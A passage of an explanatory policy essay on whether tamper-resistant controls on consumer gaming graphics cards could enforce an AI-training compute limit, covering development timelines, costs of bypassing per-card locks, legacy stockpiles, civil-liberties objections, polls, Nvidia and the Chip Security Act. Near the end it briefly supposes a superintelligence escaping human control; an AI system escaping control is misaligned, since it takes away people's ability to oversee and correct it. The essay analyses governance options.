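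People who followed the field had reason to expect the 2025 findings. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare 2024) had already said that current trusted execution environments, the protected areas on which confidential computing depends, were not secure against physical attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that designers of confidential-computing systems generally don't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks. The findings are good evidence against using today's features to control what owners do, but weaker evidence about chips that engineers might design to resist attacks by their owners.

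### How long stronger protection would take

CNAS said in January 2024 that the protection needed depends on the attacker, and it distinguished three settings. Scher and colleagues and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* report CNAS's estimates for the two harder settings. The estimate of months for the easiest setting is the figure that *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives for a firmware update.

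| Setting | Attacker | Protection | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Someone who makes little effort to break the control | Firmware update that uses existing security features | Months |
| Covertly adversarial | A capable state that would face serious consequences if caught | Tamper-evident chips, with occasional inspections | 2–5 years, or months for a weaker version |
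| Openly adversarial | A state that attacks the chips and does not allow inspections | Tamper-proof chips | 4–8 years |

A tamper-evident chip shows lasting signs of an attack, while a tamper-proof one is meant to withstand it. CNAS's general estimate is that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. That is hard to reconcile with its estimate of eight years for the most demanding setting, unless the general estimate refers to a lower standard.

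Gaming cards do not fit neatly into any of these settings. Most owners belong in the first setting, because they only want to play games. Someone secretly training a forbidden model would fear being caught, as in the second setting, but tamper-evident chips deter people only if somebody eventually inspects them. Without home inspections, a card would need to be close to tamper-proof, even though its owner has far fewer resources than a state. A state or a well-funded group could also find a weakness and publish a program that lets everyone else exploit it.

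Random checks by post could reveal some tampering, but they would be unlikely to find one cluster of 38 cards among ten million.

In November 2025, almost two years after CNAS published its estimates, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They therefore expected protection for the covertly adversarial setting to take another two to five years. They thought adding it to existing chips might take only one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were, but governments would not know where most gaming cards are.

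Work since then has not changed this assessment much. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* (2026) describes one start-up, Tamper Sec, that is developing physical protection data centres could add to existing servers, and another, Earendil, that is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the design that would let regulators update a chip's rules, received about $4 million in November 2024. Its developers demonstrated an early prototype that month, but the work has since stalled. With little confidence, the article shortens CNAS's longer estimates by about a year. It gives a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, but only about 15% if governments do nothing to encourage it.

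These products are for data centres, where few people handle the hardware. Gamers, however, clean their cards, replace fans and fit better coolers. If 2% of ten million owners opened their cards each year, and one in a hundred of these repairs wrongly triggered a self-destructing enclosure, 2,000 innocent people would lose their cards annually. A less sensitive enclosure would destroy fewer cards but would be easier to defeat.

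Protection also takes up space on the chip. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* allows about 40,000 transistors for each security block, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1% of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this budget as tight once designers add defences like those in bank cards and payment terminals, which also require power and engineering time.

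### Whether an imperfect control is good enough

Supporters of chip controls can reply that a control doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, as long as breaking it costs more than obeying the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes this argument about companies and well-funded non-state groups. According to the paper, states could defeat individual chips, but not thousands of them at a reasonable cost, and inspectors could find evidence of the tampering later.

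A lock that must be removed from each card by hand works well against large projects. If unlocking a card cost $500 and ruined one card in five, a company that wanted 10,000 unlocked RTX 5090s would have to buy 12,500 and spend about $31 million, compared with $20 million for the same number of ordinary cards. It would also need a workshop, a supply of replacement cards and a way to dispose of 2,500 broken ones. Its suppliers or employees might report it, and any legal project would find it easier to rent computing power from a monitored data centre.

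The same costs would hardly stop someone who wanted 38 cards. They would need to buy 48, and the price would rise from $76,000 to about $120,000. That might discourage a hobbyist, but a determined group could raise the money, and one technician could do the work without attracting attention.

Ways of defeating the controls are easier to notice when they spread as software, because officials can download them too. CNAS recommends paying researchers who report weaknesses in chips, starting with a public prize, so that manufacturers can fix them before anyone publishes an attack. A group could avoid notice by keeping its program secret, but then few other people could use it. A state, however, could keep a program secret and still use it on a warehouse of 100,000 cards, which inspectors would have to find.

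The defenders' argument is therefore convincing as long as dangerous training requires many cards and no working program is public. It is much weaker if a few cards are enough, because then the cost and visibility of defeating the control at scale don't matter.

### Cards already in use

Even a perfect control would cover only new cards at first. Suppose that every card lasts six years and that sales are the same each year. When the new rule takes effect, none of the cards in use have controls, and one-sixth of them wear out every year. After *t* years, the share without controls is:

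(6 − *t*) ÷ 6

The share falls to 83% after one year, 50% after three and 17% after five. However, the number of old cards matters, not their share. The next table shows how many clusters just over the limit people could build from the old cards, first under MIRI's present limit and then under one that falls by a factor of three each year. It again assumes sales of 350,000 cards a year, each as fast as the RTX 5090.

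| Years after the rule | Share without controls | Cards without controls | Possible clusters, present limit | Possible clusters, falling limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 1,750,000 | 46,000 | 135,000 |
| 3 | 50% | 1,050,000 | 28,000 | 525,000 |
| 5 | 17% | 350,000 | 9,200 | 350,000 |

If the limit falls, the old cards could form almost four times as many clusters after three years as after one, even though fewer cards remain. By the fifth year, each remaining card would exceed the limit by itself.

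Six years is also only an assumption. Many owners replace working cards because new games need faster ones. If unrestricted cards became scarce and valuable, people would keep them in use longer by repairing and reselling them.

A firmware update could add weak controls to some old cards much sooner. Most gamers would probably install it if new games required it, but Scher and colleagues point out that chip owners could refuse to update. If 90% of owners installed it when the rule took effect, 210,000 of the 2.1 million fast cards would remain unrestricted. Those 210,000 would probably include nearly all the cards owned by people who wanted to train forbidden models.

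Buying back all 2.1 million cards at the RTX 5090's launch price would cost about $4.2 billion. A government could afford that, but the buyback would work only if owners sold their cards. The cost would rise as the falling limit reached cheaper cards, because people own far more of those.

Stockpiling would slow the change further. Manufacturers need time to add controls, so buyers would probably know about the rule well in advance. If they bought twice as many cards as usual during the two years before it took effect, 700,000 cards without controls would remain after five years instead of 350,000. These would make up 29% of all cards in use, assuming later sales were normal. Cards kept in sealed boxes would last even longer. According to news reports cited by IAPS, Chinese resellers were already stockpiling gaming cards altered for AI.

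Foreign manufacture could prevent the share of cards without controls from ever reaching zero. If companies outside the agreement made 10% of new cards and left out the controls, the share would be 85% after one year, 55% after three and 25% after five, before levelling off at 10%. It might rise if buyers preferred unrestricted cards.

For now, the countries that lead the supply chain could probably prevent this. CNAS notes that only a few allied countries would have to cooperate to put controls on all the most advanced AI chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this concentration may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. It cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the other country to develop its own chips faster. Under MIRI's draft, Chinese manufacturers would have to obey the same rules, so the main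 risk would come from countries that did not join.

If tamper-proof cards took four to eight years to develop and the old cards took another six to disappear, the change would take 10 to 14 years. With training methods improving threefold each year, a single RTX 5090 would exceed the falling limit after 3.3 years. Strong controls on consumer cards would therefore come far too late unless governments also slowed that improvement or started well before the cards became dangerous.

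MIRI thinks that most graphics cards made for uses outside data centres are not yet powerful enough to need monitoring, so there may still be time to introduce controls before they are needed. CNAS suggests that governments could require security features in the most powerful AI chips and leave those features off until they are needed. If manufacturers did the same with gaming cards, most cards without the features might be out of use before anyone switched them on, but attackers would also have had those years to study them.

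## Whether the public, manufacturers and governments would accept controls

A dormant control in every gaming card would give governments power over people's computers before there was any reason to use it. Many owners would object even if the control worked perfectly. Chipmakers would also have to build it, and other governments would have to require it too, because people can easily carry cards across borders.

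### The case for leaving computers alone

People use their computers to write, work, organise politically and talk in private, so a rule about what a computer may run affects far more than AI. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech covers computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Under a signed-code rule, people would need someone else's approval before running a program they had written themselves. It is unclear how a court would treat such a rule, but it resembles the licensing of printers, which free-speech law has long opposed.

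The power to license computing can also serve other ends. An authority that signs approved programs can refuse to sign an encrypted messenger, and whoever runs the server that renews chip licences can cut off a dissident. Governments have already pressured companies that control what people can install. In 2017 Apple removed censorship-evading apps from its Chinese store. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition party's voting app after the authorities reportedly threatened their local staff.

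The limit is supposed to fall as training methods improve, so accepting a rule about 38 gaming cards also means accepting a procedure that could cover a single card within a few years. Critics of new rules often warn that a narrow rule will spread, and supporters of this one can't dismiss that warning as speculation, as they usually could.

No one knows how to restrict only the dangerous uses of consumer hardware. An expert who advised the US government on chip export controls spent months looking for a way to block those uses while protecting people's privacy and freedom in nearly everything else, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. Everyone would have to accept controls meant to stop a handful of people.

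Controls that restrict owners can also make their computers less secure. Rohlf (2024) points out that hardware governance is conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the locks that publishers put on music and films. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold CDs that installed hidden copy-protection software on customers' computers, and virus writers soon used it to hide their own programs.

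Restricting home computers would leave the fastest chips with governments and licensed companies. Everyone else would have to use AI on a company's servers, where the company can read what they type. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had debated months earlier whether to tell the police about the killer's account. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Astral Codex Ten essay, cites this case as evidence that people already put up with more surveillance than chip rules would bring. But the case also shows why someone might want to run a model at home.

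### The defenders' reply

The essay compares Plan A, its preferred agreement between the United States and China, to American rules on addictive medicines. Factories that make the sedative Xanax and pharmacies that buy it register with the government and accept inspections. The drug still costs only $14 a month, and most people never notice the rules. The essay's guess is that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how strictly it is regulated.

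This comparison is convincing for factories and data centres but less so for home computers. Pharmacies record each patient's purchase in a database that doctors can search, much as a chip registry would record each buyer. But putting a meter or a usage licence on a gaming card would be roughly like monitoring how patients take their pills at home, which nobody does.

Plan A would not require licences for consumer devices, though governments might tax or cap production until manufacturers had redesigned the chips. The essay accepts that this would restrict freedom, as would a ban on training new models for public download, but denies that any of these measures involves surveillance. A tax would avoid monitoring, but people with little money would be the first to go without devices.

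MIRI replies that unrestricted AI is the greater threat to freedom. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the current course carries more such risk. They warn that governments could use AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression, which could concentrate power to an extreme degree. The essay adds that the company that wins the race to build superintelligence might dominate the economy or be taken over by its government. Plan A predicts that under its agreement about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035.

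A ruler with obedient AI systems might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whose refusal has brought down many dictators. If the AI race leads to that, a licence for graphics cards is a minor burden by comparison. But that outcome is conjecture, and so is the claim that a treaty would carry less risk, because nobody has seen either a superintelligence or a worldwide agreement to prevent one.

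MIRI's comparison also concerns its whole agreement, most of which deals with data centres. A government deciding whether to extend controls to homes should ask how much safety that would add and how much freedom it would take away. As long as dangerous training takes dozens of cards, extending controls adds fairly little safety, and Scher and colleagues themselves think monitoring home computers would be wrong. If one card were enough, controls on homes might be the only protection left, and their argument would be much stronger.

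From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that limits on hardware threaten individual rights less than limits on software or publishing. It also prefers a numerical limit that applies to every company to a licensing agency, which might favour established companies. That reasoning supports a ceiling on card speed rather than a research ban or a licence that depends on an official's judgment.

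### What polls have asked

Surveys by the Pew Research Center, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute suggest that most Americans want limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, campaigns for such limits, so its choice of questions deserves more caution.

| Survey | Sample | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, published April 2025 | About 5,400 US adults, August 2024 | Is your greater worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
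| Gallup, 2025 | About 3,100 US adults, April–May 2025 | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | Keep the rules 80%, develop as fast as possible 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, should companies develop superhuman AI? | Not until it is proven safe, or never 64%; fast and without regulation 5% |

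None of these questions mentions a personal computer. Gallup asked whether people would accept slower progress in AI, which has no drawback that most of them can see today. Someone could sincerely want companies to stop building superintelligence and still refuse to buy a gaming card that needed a monthly licence. Any claim about whether most people would refuse is a guess until a pollster describes such a card, including its price and drawbacks, and asks people whether they would buy it.

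Tens of thousands of people signed a public statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Signatures show that a cause has committed supporters, but not how many people disagree.

### The Clipper chip and the Pentium III

Two American disputes in the 1990s give a better idea of how people react to controls in their own devices. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key. Two government agencies would each hold half and release it to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. Companies and individuals did not have to use the chip, but the administration hoped that government purchases would make it a standard.

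Civil-liberties groups, cryptographers and technology companies objected to the Clipper chip, and more than 40,000 people signed an electronic petition against it. In a 1994 poll of 1,000 Americans for *Time* and CNN, 80% opposed the chip after pollsters described it. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while bypassing the part that gave the government access. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies began selling alternatives and advertising their privacy. Few people bought the chip, and by 1996 the plan had failed.

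In January 1999, Intel said its new Pentium III processor would carry a serial number that software could read. Intel thought this would help online shops recognise customers and help companies keep track of their computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott within days, and Intel promised to supply software that turned the number off by default. The German magazine *c't* then reported that a program could turn it back on without the owner's knowledge. In 2000 Intel said it would leave the number out of its next generation of processors.

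Neither feature restricted what anyone could do with a computer, so a licence or a meter might well meet stronger opposition. But organised groups led both campaigns, and many people bought Pentium IIIs anyway. Also, no one claimed that the serial number would prevent a catastrophe.

Buyers have since accepted similar technology when it seemed to serve them. Since 2021 Microsoft has officially required a Trusted Platform Module in computers that run Windows 11. This security chip has its own permanent key, but it mainly protects the owner's files and passwords. A control on AI training would protect other people from the owner, so it would be harder to persuade buyers of its benefits, as with the locks on phones and consoles.

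### What one blog's readers objected to

Readers' comments on Astral Codex Ten show which parts of chip regulation bother people who follow the subject. The commenters chose to take part, and many are unusually interested in computers, so their comments cannot substitute for a survey.

One reader had built a home computer from old server parts in 2016 and feared losing the right to do so again. They avoided Nvidia's cards because of the limiter on cryptocurrency mining and particularly disliked the idea of chips that refuse to train AI. The reader would support regulating only hardware too powerful to run from a normal 120-volt outlet, and only if that limit rose as technology improved.

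An ordinary American outlet can supply about 1,440 watts continuously, enough for a computer with two RTX 5090s. Two such cards are far below MIRI's limit today, but if the limit fell threefold each year, they would exceed it after two years and eight months. This reader could therefore accept the regime for a while, but not permanently, because the regime requires the limit to fall and the reader wants it to rise.

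A defender of chip rules argued that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time, citing the number of rodent hairs that American food inspectors allow in apple butter. Another reader replied that nobody pays extra for apple butter with more hairs in it, whereas manufacturers would profit by designing chips just below any threshold. This reader predicted that people would then train AI on those chips and that officials would respond by regulating nearly every computer. Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its cards to fit under export limits, which supports the claim about manufacturers.

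One commenter accepted that hardware needed restrictions but would rather go back to the computers of 10 or 20 years ago than use newer ones with locked functions. That preference would favour a speed limit over built-in controls. Another asked why anyone should care what a few hobbyists hate when the survival of the species might be at stake, and someone replied that hobbyists vote.

People argued about whether they could still build gaming PCs even though Plan A would leave current consumer devices alone. A commenter counted about 250 posts on the subject on a related forum, and only about one pointing out that the plan would not affect graphics cards. An exemption evidently reassures people only if they notice it and believe it will last.

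### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has opposed controls in much the same language as privacy groups. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber points out that hospitals use the chips in scanners and airports use them in radar systems, so a switch that stopped the wrong chips could hurt people. He also warned that such features would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025), and cited the Clipper chip as a warning, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

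Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. Owners could decline to use such software, so it would not enforce a cap on training.

Nvidia has also appealed to gamers. When the Biden administration announced worldwide export rules for AI chips in January 2025, Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle complained that they would control technology already common in gaming PCs. If Nvidia made that argument against rules that mainly covered data-centre chips, it would surely make it against a law that covered gaming cards.

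Nvidia's public objections to chip tracking don't show whether it could build it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports tracking, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

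Tracking chips is not expensive. CSIS reports estimates of under $1 million for a firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that check locations. It thinks chipmakers worry less about the cost than about foreign customers seeing American chips as tools of the US government and buying from someone else.

Nvidia changed its position on 30 November 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its free tracking software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* added that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia would also inspect customers' sites.

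The announcement came while Congress was questioning Nvidia about smuggling and about an alleged Chinese espionage case, which Beijing called unfounded. A year earlier, with the White House's support, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying campaign against another chip bill. Political pressure can therefore sway a manufacturer that has resisted for years, at least on data-centre chips. It is unclear whether it would work for gaming cards, because Nvidia would have to impose the control on millions of individual customers, who could keep their old cards instead of buying new ones.

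### Congress and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill behind much of this pressure, would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips had not been diverted to countries such as China. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Few proposals on AI have that much support from both parties, but the bill's sponsors wrote it to avoid affecting consumers.

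*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would exempt chips not "designed or marketed for use in a data center" and any chip inside the United States. It does not direct officials to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area. Exporters could meet the requirement with regular audits or a reliable company's statement that all its chips were accounted for.

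The bill's sponsors also dropped some of its more intrusive ideas. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft, has passages on studying ways to verify what chips are doing and to change how illegally acquired chips work. Huizenga's version omits both, though it lets officials study any other method they consider appropriate.

By early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. In November the Trump administration had still not endorsed the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

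The act would show that Congress is willing to track expensive chips owned by foreign companies, but it provides very little evidence about whether Congress would also track an American voter's gaming computer.

### China's objections

China has objected to American controls that it only suspected were present. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. The regulator demanded documents, and Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed.

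The regulator may also have had commercial motives, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. But other governments have similar worries about American equipment. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because they fear the United States could control it through its software.

China would help write a treaty, unlike an American export rule. Both governments could inspect the design of a control and hold one of the keys needed to change it. That might satisfy Chinese officials who object to control by the United States alone, but no government has tested this arrangement on a commercial chip. It would not satisfy Chinese or American owners who don't want either government controlling their cards.

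### What might change people's minds

A serious incident would probably change opinion fastest. Within four weeks of a gunman killing 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's parliament voted 119 to one to ban most semi-automatic weapons. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used the act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and two years later Congress ended that programme.

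These cases are evidence that the public and legislators will accept measures after a disaster that they would have refused before it. They also support the civil-liberties argument, because laws passed in a hurry can give officials more power than most people realise. An AI incident might not build support for controls on home computers if the system came from a large company's data centre, since people would then blame the company. And if the first incident is a superintelligence escaping human control, it would come too late to change anyone's mind.

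The progress of the Chip Security Act suggests that a narrow scope makes controls much more acceptable. A government could start with the few cards fast enough to matter for AI training, put the threshold in law and require a new vote to lower it. That would address the fear that officials will quietly extend the rule. But requiring a vote would also cause delays when better training methods meant the threshold had to be lowered quickly, and nobody knows whether voters would keep agreeing to lower it.

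Contact-tracing apps suggest that better privacy can make a rejected scheme acceptable, but that most people may still not take part voluntarily, even during a pandemic. In 2020 Norway suspended an app that sent people's movements to a central database, after the country's data-protection authority objected, and later introduced one that kept the records on each phone. About 28% of the population of England and Wales regularly used an app with a similar design. A chip that proved it had stayed within a training cap without revealing anything else might win over some critics, but this is conjecture because no such chip exists for consumers. Its owners would also still have a computer that could reject their instructions.

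Compensation can reduce opposition from people who would lose something they had bought legally. New Zealand paid about NZ$100 million for some 56,000 newly banned guns and thousands of parts, though nobody knew how many owners had kept theirs. A government could buy back fast graphics cards or subsidise new ones with controls. Most gamers might accept $200 off a controlled card that ran every game as well as before. For ten million cards, this would cost $2 billion. People who wanted to train a forbidden model would not be swayed by the discount, nor would people who object to the control on principle.

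Manufacturers might accept controls in exchange for looser export rules. Huizenga's amendment calls for officials to consider such rules for chips that carry security mechanisms, which would let Nvidia sell to more customers in return for its cooperation. A similar offer might persuade Nvidia to build controls into gaming cards, but only if the extra sales abroad were worth more than the sales it lost at home.
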